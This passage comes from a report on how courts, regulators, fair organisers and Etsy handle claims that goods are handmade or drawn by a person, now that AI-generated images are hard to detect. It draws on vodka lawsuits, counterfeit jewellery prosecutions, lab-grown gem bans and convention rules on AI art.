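Tito's Handmade Vodka fared less well. Its maker, Fifth Generation, faced at least ten group lawsuits in about eighteen months, according to *another judge chimes in on titos* (2016). The label also said the vodka came from "an old fashioned pot still", and some judges treated that statement differently from "handmade". In *Pye et al v. Fifth Generation Inc et al* (2015), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida, Hinkle again ruled that "handmade" on its own couldn't support a claim. But he let the buyers pursue a breach of warranty claim over the pot still, because it is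 a particular piece of equipment and the statement that the vodka came from one was either true or false. He threw out their claim under Florida's deceptive practices law because a federal regulator had approved the label, and Florida exempts whatever federal law specifically permits.

Judges in California and New York disagreed with him on both points. The law firm Locke Lord (2015) reports that in Hofmann, the California case, the court declined to defer to the regulator, seeing no evidence that it had ever investigated the word "handmade". The court also thought buyers could care about the difference between an old-fashioned pot still and a modern column still. In New York, Judge Brenda Sannes ruled in January 2016 that both claims could plausibly lead a reasonable buyer to expect a hands-on, small-batch process. By then suits over Tito's had failed entirely in Illinois and Alabama.

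The Florida buyers eventually lost on the claim that had looked strongest. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Order Granting Summary Judgment* (2016), Hinkle found the pot still statement true in the sense the distiller had reasonably intended. The buyers appealed but dropped the appeal in March 2017, according to the timeline in *Tito's Handmade Vodkas*, from the watchdog group Truth in Advertising.

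These cases differ from the heron print because a distillery has stills, staff and output figures that can be checked. The New York plaintiff could allege that the plant turned out 500 cases an hour, and the parties argued mostly about what the words meant. The meaning of "I drew it" is clear, but there may be no production site to inspect.

The cases do help with the wording of a declaration. Claims over the word "handmade" survived in some courts and failed in others, but both Hinkle and Sannes allowed a claim about a specific piece of equipment to proceed, so the distiller had to answer it on the facts. If a fair asks sellers to promise "authentic" or "handcrafted" work, a seller can argue that the promise meant little. If it asks whether software generated any part of the image, the answer is either true or false.

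Small sellers also have less room to argue that a word like "handcrafted" is too vague to deceive. Tushnet (2024), in *bad influence*, reports that in a later case, over Blue Ice vodka, the court held that whether the word deceives depends partly on the size of the brand. Blue Ice was allegedly not a mass seller, so buyers could reasonably take the word at face value. An illustrator selling at a market is smaller still, and people do draw by hand. The defence that nobody could have believed the claim, which worked for Maker's Mark, would probably fail for the illustrator.

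Winning the argument over meaning didn't get the New York plaintiff very far. Horvath and Kirk Fair (2018), in *Singleton v. Fifth Generation, Inc*, describe what happened when he asked in 2017 to sue on behalf of all New York buyers. Sannes accepted that materiality is an objective question with one answer for everybody. But the plaintiff also needed a single method for calculating how much extra the buyers had paid because of the word "handmade", and she rejected all three that his experts proposed:

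- A comparison of Tito's price with those of Skyy and Smirnoff didn't establish that the three vodkas were otherwise alike.
- A survey asking people to choose between hypothetical vodkas left unclear whether they would see the Tito's name, so it couldn't separate the value of the word from the value of the brand.
- A statistical analysis of all vodka prices in New York had no measure of quality.

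She refused to let the group sue, and the case settled the following year. Hardly anyone will hire a lawyer alone over a £40 print. The calculation might be a little easier for pictures than for vodka, since a researcher can show people the same image with and without the words "drawn by hand", but a court would probably still want the results tied to prices buyers paid.

### Who has to prove what

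In a private lawsuit in the United States, the buyer has to supply the facts. The Florida buyers lost on the "handmade" claim partly because they couldn't contradict the distillers' account of how they made their spirits.

The FTC has an easier route. Its policy on advertising substantiation, attached to a 1984 decision, requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for any objective claim before publishing it. Publishing without one breaks the law, even if the claim later turns out to be true. How much evidence is reasonable depends on the type of claim and product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of the evidence, and how much experts in the field would expect. Investigators ask for the evidence privately, by letter or formal demand. They may consider evidence the company gathered after publication, for instance when deciding whether to bring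 a case, but it can't replace evidence the company should have had beforehand. The order against Workado, which overstated its AI detector's accuracy, imposes the same duty on claims about a detector.

This changes the question from whether AI drew the heron to what evidence the seller had when she wrote "hand-drawn." The new question is much easier to answer for a shop that sells other people's prints, because the shop either got evidence from its illustrators, such as sketches or layered files, or took their word.

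The rule's requirements are less clear for someone who says she drew the picture herself. A pill seller needs tests to know that the pill works, but an illustrator knows first-hand whether she drew a picture, and an honest one may have thrown away her sketches. However, the FTC considers the cost of evidence, and saving a layered file costs almost nothing. The agency could reasonably expect digital artists to keep their files and be more lenient with watercolourists. If it accepted a seller's memory as a reasonable basis for the claim, the rule would catch careless resellers but miss confident liars.

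European law gives courts a similar power more directly. The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) leaves the burden of proof to each country's law, but Article 12 requires member states to let courts or agencies demand evidence from a trader that a factual claim is accurate. If the trader provides too little evidence or none, the court or agency may treat the claim as inaccurate. It may demand evidence only where that seems appropriate in the particular case, after weighing the legitimate interests of both sides, so a court might hesitate to make an artist hand over unpublished work.

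Where a court does require a seller to support a handmade claim with evidence, it no longer needs a detector or any other proof that AI made the picture, because having no record of the work can be enough for the seller to lose. This is probably the strongest tool in consumer law when AI-made and handmade work can't be told apart. It can also penalize an honest painter who never kept a sketch. That harm is easier to avoid than a detector's mistakes, though, since a painter who knows the rule can start keeping sketches, while a writer can't do much about prose that resembles a language model's.

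In the UK, the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* has governed unfair trading since April 2025. It bans "misleading actions", which include giving false information about a product and presenting it in a way that is likely to deceive overall, even if every statement is true. In both cases, the practice must also be likely to make the average consumer take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken. Local trading standards departments must enforce the ban, and the national regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, may enforce it too.

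A misleading action is also a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the trader meant to mislead, but they do have to prove that "I drew it" was false. The trader can then escape conviction by proving that the offence came from a mistake, from relying on someone else's information or from some other cause outside the trader's control, and that he or she took all reasonable precautions. A gallery that hung AI pictures because an illustrator lied to it would therefore have to persuade the court that getting a signed declaration from the illustrator was precaution enough, or show that it had done more.

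Prosecutors must also start a case within three years of the offence or one year of discovering it, whichever comes first. If a buyer learns five years after the sale that a picture sold as handmade was generated by AI, it is too late for a prosecution over that sale.

Enforcers can go to a civil court instead. Under Part 3 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, the court can order a trader to stop and to publish a correction, and can impose a penalty of up to £300,000 or 10% of turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum penalty for any business with a turnover under £3 million is £300,000, which is far more than a stallholder could earn from lying.

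### Three sellers of counterfeit Native American jewellery

Under the Indian Arts and Crafts Act, a US law, sellers may market goods as Native American-made only if the maker was a certified Indian artisan or was enrolled in a federally or state-recognized tribe, according to Tribal Business News. Like "drawn by a human", this claim is about who made the thing, and a good copy can look authentic. The Interior Department's Indian Arts and Crafts Board administers the Act, and US Fish and Wildlife Service agents investigate. Defendants in three cases pleaded guilty in 2026.

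Jose Farinango Muenala sold jewellery at dozens of art shows from 2012 under the name Southwest Expressions. He told customers that he was a third-generation jeweller from Taos Pueblo in New Mexico, and that he or other Pueblo Indians had made the pieces by hand. Factories in the Philippines had mass-produced them. In January 2023, at least ten years after he started, the Board received complaints about a man misrepresenting his jewellery at art shows. The Fish and Wildlife Service identified him and traced 40,905 sales, which grossed over $2,686,000. He pleaded guilty on 28 January 2026, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Man Sentenced for Misrepresenting Indian Produced Goods* (2026) reports a sentence of three years' probation and a $25,000 fine.

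That fine is about 0.9% of his revenue, or 61 cents per sale on items that averaged around $66. It is a larger share of his profit, and a criminal conviction has consequences beyond the fine, but the fine still looks low for a decade of lying.

Kiem Thanh Huynh and My Ngoc Truong ran a wholesale business in Albuquerque whose website advertised "unique and handmade southwestern jewelry". Between December 2023 and July 2024, officers intercepted six shipments from Vietnam to the business. The pieces bore inscriptions and hallmarks like those artists use to authenticate their work. The couple, as importers, failed to mark the goods with their country of origin before selling them. They then took jewellery from the intercepted shipments to two trade shows in North Carolina and told buyers that Navajo workers had made it in their Albuquerque shop.

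This case shows most clearly how investigators can prove that a claim about how something was made is false without relying on the object. The hallmarks, the evidence a buyer could see, supported the lie. But investigators could connect the pieces on sale to particular parcels from Vietnam, which contradicted what the couple said at the shows. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New Mexico Couple Pleads Guilty to Smuggling and Selling Counterfeit Native American* (2026), the two pleaded guilty in April and agreed to forfeit $341,967.98, the proceeds of their crimes. They had not yet been sentenced, and faced up to five years in prison under the Act and up to twenty for smuggling.

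From about 2020 to 2024, Molly Breivis sold jewellery she had imported from Asia through an eBay shop, attributing it to Apache, Laguna, Navajo or Zuni artists. The Fish and Wildlife Service sent her two warning letters through the Board, and she ignored both. In August 2026 she pleaded guilty and admitted to selling over $92,000 of counterfeits. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *San Francisco Woman Convicted of Selling Counterfeit Native American Jewelry* (2026), she was sentenced to time served and a $10,000 fine, about 11% of her sales, and agreed to publish a letter of apology. The warnings probably made the case against her easier, since after two letters she could hardly claim it was an honest mistake.

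None of the three press releases mentions an expert who recognized a fake by examining it. The reported evidence came from complaints, investigations of what the sellers had said and sold, and the goods' foreign origin. Because the cases ended in guilty pleas, no trial tested the evidence, and the press releases may leave some of it out.

### What a laptop leaves behind

A seller of counterfeit jewellery needs a supplier, because making thousands of cheap rings takes a factory. The factory ships the rings across a border, and each step leaves a record with someone other than the seller. A seller of AI pictures needs only a program. The table compares the evidence in the three jewellery cases with what might exist for a heron picture generated on a laptop.

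| Evidence | In the jewellery cases | For a generated picture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complaints | Complaints to the Board started the Muenala case | Possible, but a buyer or rival needs some reason for suspicion |
| What the seller said | Website text, eBay listings, talk at shows | Just as available, and a written declaration is better |
| Sales records | 40,905 sales traced over eleven years | Just as available, and may show more pictures than one person could draw |
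| Import records | Six intercepted shipments from Vietnam | None |
| Origin marks | Importers had to mark the goods and hadn't | None, unless the AI tool embeds a mark that survives |
| Record of the making | Foreign manufacture | An account history with an AI company, or files on the seller's own computer |

With AI-generated images, investigators can establish what the seller claimed and how much money came in about as well as they can with physical goods. But they have no shipment to use as evidence, like the one that turned suspicion into proof in the Huynh and Truong case. The closest substitute is the seller's account history with the company that runs the image generator, if the seller used such a company and it kept the records. A payment to the company proves little by itself, since an illustrator may use the program for backgrounds or for fun. A seller who runs a freely downloadable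 model on her own machine leaves no account history and can delete the files.

Volume may partly make up for this. If Muenala had made all his jewellery himself, he would have produced about ten pieces a day, every day, for eleven years. Someone who uploads thirty detailed ink drawings a day would be similarly hard to believe. But this only exposes sellers with very high output, and a person could easily draw the forty prints a stallholder might sell in a season.

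### When silence deceives

The jewellery sellers all made false statements. A cautious seller of AI prints could simply hang them up and say nothing.

In the United States, the FTC treats an omission as misleading when consumers need the missing information to avoid being misled by a claim, a practice or a reasonable expectation. Not every omission is deceptive, even if disclosure would benefit consumers. The FTC sometimes presumes that buyers will draw the wrong conclusion from silence, and sometimes looks for evidence of what they expected.

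Whether a seller misleads buyers by not disclosing that a print is AI-generated depends largely on the setting. A heron print in a discount poster shop carries little suggestion that a particular person drew it. At a craft fair advertised as handmade, where the print is signed and a jar of pens sits on the table, most visitors would assume the seller drew it. If the seller says nothing, visitors are left with a false belief that the display encouraged, and the FTC judges the overall impression. Saying the print was "designed in my studio" is worse, because it is a half-truth unless the seller also discloses the use of AI.

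If buyers come to assume that most cheap prints are AI-made, sellers who don't mention AI will mislead fewer of them, and legal claims based on that silence will get weaker. In practice, artists who draw their own work would then have to say so if they want buyers to know.

Regulators can specify in advance which facts sellers must disclose. Under the Jewelry Guides, a seller who describes a ring as precious metal without disclosing its thin rhodium coating is acting deceptively, and the FTC need not survey buyers to establish this. Sellers of laboratory-grown gemstones must likewise disclose that the stones are laboratory-grown. The EU directive allows something similar, because member states may specify in national law the main characteristics of particular products, such as collectors' items. Leaving out a listed characteristic when offering the item for sale would be a material omission.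 A country could therefore list AI generation as a main characteristic of art prints, though it would need to decide how much AI use counts.

The UK Act may already go further than that. An offer that states a product's characteristics and price must include its "main characteristics", unless they are apparent from the context, and leaving them out is unfair whether or not it would have changed anyone's decision. The Act doesn't define that phrase. A print's size and paper surely qualify, and for something sold as art, a court could well decide that being generated by software does too. A seller who hid this couldn't argue that everyone knows about AI prints, because the Act assumes the average consumer doesn't know what the trader concealed.

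Sellers still benefit from staying silent under the Act's provisions on refunds and damages, which cover misleading actions and aggressive selling but not omissions. The government has not yet brought these provisions into force, and parts of the 2008 regulations continue to apply in the meantime. Under the new provisions, a buyer who asks "did you draw this?" and hears a false yes would have a claim against the seller, but not a buyer who never asked and whom nothing in the display misled.

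## Rules at trade fairs, conventions and online marketplaces

Consumer law may do little for a buyer who never asks whether the seller drew the work, but a fair's organiser can ask every seller before the fair opens. Because sellers rent their stalls under a contract, the organiser can set the terms, decide how much proof is enough and remove a seller the same day without going to court.

Rules on AI-generated work at fairs, conventions and online marketplaces have up to five parts: admission, declaration, inspection, complaints and expulsion. The organiser first decides who gets a stall and what they may bring. Sellers then declare how their goods were made, usually by signing a promise. The organiser or an expert may inspect the goods or ask how the seller made them. Rival sellers and visitors can report what they notice, and the penalty for breaking the rule is expulsion. Evidence that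 a seller lied comes from inspections and complaints, so a strict admission rule mostly keeps out people who admit to using AI.

### Lab-grown stones at the gem fairs

In April 2024 the American Gem Trade Association (AGTA), a body for dealers in coloured gemstones and pearls, barred lab-grown stones from its fairs, starting with the one in Tucson in 2025. Exhibitors may not show them loose or in jewellery, even with a label. Dealers may still sell them elsewhere if they disclose what the stones are (AGTA, 2024).

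AGTA cited confusion as its reason. Lab-grown diamonds had disrupted the diamond market, and the board wanted visitors to know that every gem on sale was natural. It added that synthetic stones lack the value of natural ones and aren't minerals, because the British and US geological surveys define minerals as naturally occurring. AGTA represents dealers in natural stones, so its point about value is partly a sales pitch. But it also adopted a definition from the Gemological Institute of America (GIA), which runs testing laboratories, that says a synthetic gem has essentially the same chemistry, crystal structure and optical and physical properties as the natural one. So AGTA is protecting a claim about where a stone came from, much like an illustrator who writes "hand-drawn" on a heron print.

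A ban has a practical advantage over labels in a wholesale trade, where a stone may change hands several times before anyone wears it. A dealer can honestly tell a jeweller that a sapphire is lab-grown, but the label can still go missing before the stone goes on display. The FTC's guidance *Disclosure of treatments to gemstones*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, addresses a similar risk by applying the duty to disclose to sellers at every level of trade. When customers buy without seeing the stone, as they do online, the disclosure belongs in the listing. The duty applies, among other cases, when a treatment significantly affects the stone's value, whether or not a buyer could see any difference. A rule about AI in prints could use the same test.

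The ban by itself only removes stones whose owners admit they are lab-grown. A dealer who mixes a few undisclosed lab-grown stones into a tray of natural ones breaks AGTA's rule at the fair and the FTC's guidance everywhere else, but in either case someone has to identify the stones. AGTA's announcement includes nothing about inspections, and the trade relies on laboratories to tell lab-grown stones from natural ones.

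In 2015, GIA described how its New York laboratory found one such stone in a customer's pendant set with 118 diamonds. Staff measured which infrared wavelengths each stone absorbed, which shows how its nitrogen atoms are arranged. In most natural diamonds, these atoms have gathered into pairs or groups of four during the stone's long time underground. Staff found pairs in 114 of the stones and ran further tests on the other four. Two were colourless stones with groups of four, and a third had no detectable nitrogen. Staff measured the light these three gave off under stimulation and concluded that they were natural. The last was a yellow stone of a type that makes up about 0.1% of natural diamonds but is common among yellow synthetic ones. Under deep ultraviolet light, it showed the growth pattern of a crystal made in a high-pressure press. Staff took the stone, which weighed less than a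 thousandth of a gram, out of its setting and confirmed the result.

A lab-grown diamond looks like a mined one, but the way it was grown leaves physical traces that a laboratory can detect. This gives the duty to disclose some force, because a dealer who lies about a stone risks being caught if the next owner has it tested. An AI-generated picture has no such physical trace, and the patterns that detectors rely on can change with each new generator.

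It is less clear how often dealers go undetected. *Undisclosed lab-grown diamonds are out there*, an older column in the trade magazine JCK, reports that GIA found three synthetics in a parcel of 3,005 melee, the tiny diamonds that jewellers set around larger ones. That is 0.1%, compared with 0.8% in the pendant. Neither figure measures the whole trade, because both come from goods that somebody chose to send in. The column also describes a jeweller who caught a supplier selling undisclosed synthetics. The supplier said the industry tolerated 1 to 2% in melee, and JCK's writer replied that the standard under the FTC's guides is zero.

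The supplier's answer makes commercial sense, because screening melee can cost more than the stones are worth. But a buyer doesn't need to test every stone. If 1% of a large parcel is lab-grown, testing 300 random stones has about a 95% chance of finding at least one, which is enough to reject the parcel. If only 0.1% is lab-grown, the chance falls to about a quarter. Sampling can therefore keep cheating low, but not end it, if the instrument is reliable and the buyer can punish the supplier for the whole parcel.

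Diamond-growing technology also improves, and a JCK writer observed that detection catches up later each time. The writer thought detection had not yet caught up when a 5-carat lab-grown diamond, the largest of its kind GIA had seen, reached GIA's Hong Kong laboratory without disclosure. It lacked the black specks that often reveal lab-grown stones, and GIA warned that someone using only a microscope could have mistaken it for natural. More recently, another laboratory, Gemological Science International, found undisclosed lab-grown stones among natural brown diamonds in finished jewellery, according to Diamond World's *GSI Flags Undisclosed Lab-Grown Diamonds in Brown Diamond Jewellery*. It needed three instruments to confirm them, one of which it cooled with liquid nitrogen. Both laboratories earn money from testing and have a reason to publicise such finds, though the finds look sound.

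During the gap in detection, JCK's writer advised retailers to deal only with people they trusted completely, have everything independently tested, and ask for a chain of custody if possible. Only the testing involves examining the stone. Text detectors have had similar gaps, as Pangram did with Muse-Glimmer. A diamond dealer can reasonably expect the gap to close, since crystals grow under very different conditions in a press and in the earth's mantle. An art fair organiser has less reason to expect that, because developers train image generators to match human pictures and can keep training them until they do.

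### AI art at fan conventions

Fan conventions are a closer match for the heron print. Illustrators rent tables there and sell prints to the public, and organisers have no laboratory to test doubtful ones. Several American conventions have banned AI art, though the terms of the bans differ.

| Convention | What it bans | How organisers settle a doubtful case | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Diego Comic-Con, art show | Anything AI made "partially or wholly" | The coordinator decides | Exclusion from the show |
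| Los Angeles Comic Con, artists' tables | Work AI made "in whole or in significant part" | Not specified | Written warning, then possible removal without a refund |
| Dragon Con, Atlanta | AI-generated art | Asked for evidence of the process (2025 case) | Removal (2025 case) |
| FanX, Salt Lake City | AI-generated art and merchandise | Asks artists to show their process | Not specified |

From at least 2024, San Diego Comic-Con's art show accepted AI pictures if the entrant marked them as AI-produced, didn't offer them for sale, and noted in the description any particular style the prompt had asked for. After artists noticed the rule and protested in January 2026, the organisers replaced it with a ban within a day, according to 404 Media's *Comic-Con Bans AI Art After Artist Pushback*. The new text, which Graphic Policy's *San Diego Comic-Con Quietly Updates its Art Show AI Policy Reversing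 Course* (2026) reproduces, keeps one clause from the old rule, that the show's coordinator "will be the sole judge of acceptability".

The old rule rewarded lying, because entrants who admitted using AI could exhibit a picture but not sell it, while those who kept quiet could do both unless the coordinator noticed. The coordinator, Glen Wooten, told one of the protesting artists that the ban on sales was meant to discourage AI entries, so the disadvantage was deliberate. The new rule increases the incentive to lie, because entrants who admit using AI can no longer exhibit either. This isn't a decisive argument against the ban. The artists objected to AI pictures being given space beside their own work, not to the risk that visitors would mistake them for drawings, and labels don't address that objection. But an organiser who moves from labels to a ban should expect fewer honest declarations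 and will need better ways of finding undeclared AI work.

Making one person the sole judge removes the need for proof. This is probably tolerable for an art show, where a rejected artist loses a place on a wall and not a livelihood. But an artist under suspicion can't tell what would change the coordinator's mind, and the word "partially" makes this more pressing. It excludes the ink heron whose reeds came from an image generator and, read literally, also one whose colours the artist corrected with an AI tool. Los Angeles avoids excluding the colour-corrected heron by using the phrase "significant part", but someone then has to decide what is significant.

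During the last weekend of August 2025, vendors began complaining online about a Dragon Con booth selling AI images. One wrote bitterly of being on the waiting list while somebody else sold them. On Monday 1 September, the final day, staff told the booth's vendor to leave. She refused, and a police officer escorted her out. Plagiarism Today's *The AI Wars Come to DragonCon* (2025), written just afterwards, could not establish how the organisers had reached their decision or whether the vendor contract banned AI.

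Dragon Con said in a statement to Deseret News that every vendor had signed a contract agreeing not to sell AI-generated art. After someone reported the booth, the organisers asked the artist for "videos and other materials demonstrating her process", which they said clearly showed that she had used AI. This is the organisers' account, and it doesn't describe the videos. If it is accurate, the prints may have raised suspicion, but the proof came from evidence of her process, which she supplied herself.

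Organisers can't count on that, because a more careful vendor would have sent nothing, or something less revealing. Unless the contract also requires vendors to show their process on request, the organiser then has to prove AI use some other way. Dragon Con's statement mentions no such requirement.

The penalty also came late. A vendor removed on the last day has already made most of the weekend's sales, and this one messaged a fellow vendor to boast about hers. Los Angeles Comic Con is more lenient still. Under its *Artist Alley AI Policy*, an artist may get one written warning and must take the offending items off the table at once, and only a second violation may lead to removal. Suppose again that lying earns a seller £1,500 and that a first exposure costs £300 in unsold prints. Lying then pays even for someone certain to be caught, as long as the warning comes late enough. But a mild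 first penalty suits a rule that staff enforce by eye, because the evidence may be uncertain and a mistaken warning does much less harm than a mistaken expulsion.

FanX, in Utah, announced its ban a few days after the Dragon Con removal and partly because of it. Its founder, Dan Farr, told Deseret News that detection software was often wrong. He hoped that artists would follow an honour code, and planned to ask them to show their process if anyone raised concerns. Axios' *FanX bans AI art from vendor floor* reports that FanX also offered refunds to exhibitors who had planned to sell AI art. The refund may be the most useful part of these rules, because a vendor who has already paid for a booth and printed the stock has a strong reason to hide how it was made, and a refund weakens that reason. By 5 September Farr knew of one vendor who had dropped out, but he wasn't sure that the rule was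 the reason.

Most of the monitoring at these events is done by other vendors, who have money at stake. Painted Dragon Studios, a two-artist business, told its followers that a booth opposite theirs at an Atlanta convention in July 2025 had sold AI-generated dragons on canvas for very little. The pair had to cut their own prices heavily in the hope of covering the booth fee. Such vendors will inspect a neighbour's table without being paid, and as professional artists they recognise AI pictures better than the public does. They also gain if a competitor leaves, so some of their accusations will be wrong or spiteful. Farr said one reason for having a clear policy was to avoid a witch hunt.

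Organisers don't enforce the rules equally. In August 2025 the telecoms company Bell, a major sponsor of FanExpo Canada, ran a booth there that made AI portraits of visitors. When artists protested, somebody called the police on them. Plagiarism Today points out that closing a small booth is far easier than turning away a major sponsor. Tiana Oreglia, one of the artists who objected to San Diego's old rule, told 404 Media that she had seen more AI art at conventions despite the bans. At one event in San Francisco she saw it in the dealers' hall but not in the artists' section, though she mostly stayed at her own table.

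### Etsy's categories

Etsy, the online marketplace for craft and vintage goods, allows AI-made art and relies on sellers to disclose it. Its June 2025 Creativity Standards divide everything on the site into four categories. Goods "made by a seller" include a chair the seller built with a power saw and items made at home from the seller's own design with a laser printer, a 3D printer or a computerised embroidery machine. "Designed by a seller" covers original designs that another company prints or that the buyer downloads. "Handpicked by a seller" covers vintage items at least 20 years old, natural objects such as shells, and gift baskets. "Sourced by a seller" covers craft and party supplies and items printed with the buyer's own text or picture.

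Etsy puts AI pictures in the "designed" category if they come from the seller's original prompts, and the seller must disclose the use of AI in the listing description. Etsy may remove a listing that breaks the Standards, and the seller still owes the fees. Someone who generates a picture of a heron and prints it at home could arguably claim the "made by a seller" category too, since the Standards allow computerised tools and don't specify whether a prompt counts as an original design in that category. A buyer could then take "made by a seller" to mean "drawn by a person" even though the seller had broken no rule, and only the AI disclosure would correct the mistake.

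Under Etsy's *Seller Policy* (2026), in force since July, sellers must also accurately represent who made an item and how. Etsy looks for violations using automated systems, staff checks, and reports from members and outsiders. It may suspend or close a seller's account and any accounts it decides are related. It can also refund a buyer whose item doesn't match its description and recover the money from the seller.

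These penalties are respectable, but many active Etsy buyers still report being unable to tell which items involve AI, as Etsy admitted when it tightened its rules on 22 October 2026. This was one of the top three things keeping them from shopping more often, according to Morton (2026), in *Etsy Bans AI-Generated Patterns, Tightens Listing Photo Rules*. If every seller obeyed the disclosure rule and every buyer read the descriptions, that complaint would largely disappear. Either many sellers aren't disclosing, or a line in the description is too easy to miss, and Etsy's admission doesn't show which.

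The October changes are mostly about things that a buyer or a moderator can check:

- Most listings need at least one photograph of the actual item against a real background, without even cropping or brightening.
- Sellers may not use bots to create products or listings in bulk. Each AI-made item needs the seller's own prompting, selection and creative input.
- Knitting patterns, recipes, building plans and other instructions may not be AI-generated at all, and the listing must show a real result that somebody made by following them.

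Etsy sellers must still disclose when they use AI to create an item. Etsy rejected a complete ban because, one of its vice presidents said, a ban would treat very different uses "as if they were the same" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Etsy forces sellers to show one unaltered photo in every listing*). Etsy's announcement did not specify the penalties for individual violations or what would happen to existing listings.

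The new photograph is useful evidence for instructions, because nobody can make the toy in the picture by following a nonsensical crochet pattern. A buyer would discover the problem after a few hours of crocheting, so Etsy's outright ban on AI covers a category where buyers can eventually catch the seller. For a heron print, an unedited photograph proves that the print exists and roughly what it looks like, but not whether someone drew it or generated it from a prompt. The rule against bulk creation is even harder to check, because Etsy hasn't said how much human involvement is enough and a moderator sees only the finished listing.

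Etsy has a commercial reason to get this right. Wahba (2026), in *Etsy’s new CEO cracks down on AI listings*, reports that active buyers fell from about 93 million in 2023 to 86.5 million at the end of 2025. The number rose in the third quarter of 2026, for the first time in two years, but the October rules can't have caused that because Etsy announced them after the quarter ended.

### Resold goods and removal counts

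Etsy has long banned most reselling of factory goods, and outsiders can check how well it enforces this rule about how items are made. In March 2023 the British consumer group Which? took the first page of "handmade" results in several categories, including furniture, toys and clothes, and ran Google image searches on the photographs. Of 192 items, 23 (12%) were also on sale elsewhere. All but two of these cost more on Etsy, and nine cost more than twice as much. Which?'s *Etsy sellers ripping off customers by charging up to seven times more* gives the example of a children's activity book priced at £27.98 that Alibaba, a Chinese wholesale site, offered for £4. Six of one seller's 19 "handmade" items came from the supermarket Asda.

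Which?'s *Etsy sellers duping buyers with 'handmade' items* counted a match only if at least one photograph was identical, and left out items whose design might differ slightly. The 12% therefore probably understates reselling in those categories, since the search misses resellers who take new photographs. An identical photograph could also mean that a factory copied a genuine maker's picture, although that is unlikely to explain the match with Asda's side tables. The first page of a few categories also isn't a random sample of the site. Etsy removed some of the sellers after hearing from Which?, so ordinary web searches had exposed sellers whom Etsy's own checks had missed. Some of them had Etsy's "star seller" badge, a reward for things like prompt replies and good reviews.

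An image search can identify a mass-produced table because another shop is selling the same table under its real name. An image generator can produce a different picture for every listing, so there is no second copy to find. The search therefore misses undisclosed AI art, much as customs officers do.

Good outside evidence doesn't always lead to action. *AI is just the newest threat to Etsy's handmade promise* (Sataua, 2026) describes a buyer who paid $4.38 for picnic table plans. The instructions were for a different table, and a cedar trade group offered them free on its website. The photograph belonged to a furniture company, which confirmed that it had never given permission. The seller refunded the buyer, who then tried to alert Etsy but could no longer reach support through the order. About a year and a half after the purchase, the listing was still up. It is unclear whether AI was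 involved, and a single case proves little about six million sellers, but the evidence here was far better than anyone is likely to have about a generated print.

Etsy publishes figures on removals, but they are hard to interpret. It removed 1.9 million listings in 2022 for violations of every kind, 16% more than the year before. Etsy reported in its *2023 Transparency Report* that total removals had doubled and that removals under its handmade policy had quadrupled. According to Morton's *Etsy Releases Transparency Report For 2024*, removals fell by 25% in 2024, which Etsy attributed partly to more accurate controls and fewer false positives. These figures imply about 3.8 million removals in 2023 and 2.9 million in 2024, on a site with more than 100 million items, according to Etsy's *2024 Transparency Report* (2025).

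A rising count of recorded violations can mean more cheating or more policing, and a falling count can mean less of either. Etsy also claims that in 2023 it cut the rate at which users came across violations of its handmade rules by 60%. That rate would be a better measure of success, but Etsy can count only the violations it recognises. It may recognise a factory-made table from its photographs, but if nobody can recognise an undisclosed AI print, such prints could multiply while the measured rate fell.

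Removals also harm some sellers. EcommerceBytes' *Etsy Sellers Feel Caught Between Dropshippers and Enforcers* reports that during a 2025 livestream, sellers complained of being stuck between Etsy's takedown bots and resellers' mass-produced listings. Until that year, sellers could appeal action against their accounts but not the removal of a single listing. In *New ways to navigate listing removals* (2026), Etsy promises to let all sellers appeal listing removals across most policy areas by the end of 2026. Appeals matter more as Etsy relies on newer software. Steiner's *Etsy to Work on Letting Sellers Appeal Listing Policy Violations* (2026) reports that Etsy expanded its use of detection based on language models in 2025 and has made the misleading use of AI imagery a priority. An appeal lets a seller add context, so it is the natural place for an illustrator to submit sketches.

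### What a fair has that a website lacks

At a fair, the seller is a known person who applied and paid for a table and stands behind it all weekend answering questions about pens and paper. Sellers at neighbouring tables work in the same trade and see everything on display at once, including the prices, the number of new designs since last year and whether the styles look like one person's. These clues don't depend on a flaw in any single picture, so some will stay useful after the flaws have gone. Etsy's sellers mostly know one another only as names on a screen. They can flag a listing, but Etsy's rule against "interference" forbids them to message a buyer with a warning about a shop or to discuss a dispute in its public areas. The rule protects honest sellers from smear campaigns, but it also stops expert sellers from telling customers what they have noticed.

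An organiser can also ask a seller to draw something. A ten-minute test will expose a person who can't draw at all, but it doesn't prove that a competent illustrator drew the prints on her table, since she may use a generator to save time. The organiser can check her work by choosing particular prints and asking for the sketches or layered files behind them. If half of her forty prints are AI-made and the organiser picks three at random, the chance that at least one of the three is AI-made is 88%. If only four of the forty are, it is 28%. This check works only if she can't fake the files in time, which is easier to ensure when she has to open them on the spot.

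Almost all of this is possible online. The business professor Andrei Hagiu told Sataua that "handmade" is hard to define and harder to verify at scale, and scale is certainly part of the problem. But suppose Etsy asked 1% of its six million sellers for working files each year, and a reviewer spent fifteen minutes on each seller. That would take 15,000 hours, or about nine full-time staff. A 1% chance of an audit wouldn't deter sellers who find lying worthwhile at any risk below 15%. Auditing 15% of sellers would take about 130 staff, which is a lot but perhaps feasible for a company that told Which? it had put $50 million into trust and safety in 2022. Concentrating on shops with many new pictures or repeated flags would cost less. Etsy's Standards already let it ask sellers of vintage goods for photographs or details of an item's source and age, but they have no matching provision for handmade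 goods or for art that a seller presents as drawn by hand.

An online marketplace has an advantage over a fair because it keeps records and controls the money. A buyer who learns in March that a print from a September fair was AI-made has to find the illustrator again, and the organiser probably never handled the payment. Etsy has a record of what the seller wrote in the listing, when she uploaded each picture and who bought the print, and it can take a refund out of her account.

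## Platform labels, labelling laws and marks embedded by AI tools

Etsy's records don't show how a seller made a picture. If she used a commercial image generator, the company that runs it can embed a mark in the file. Such marks are either signed metadata, which is a statement attached to the file, or a watermark, which is a pattern in the picture, sound or wording itself. The tool adds the mark when it produces the work, so the mark doesn't depend on the seller's honesty. A platform that reads the mark can then label the picture.

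### From the image generator to the viewer

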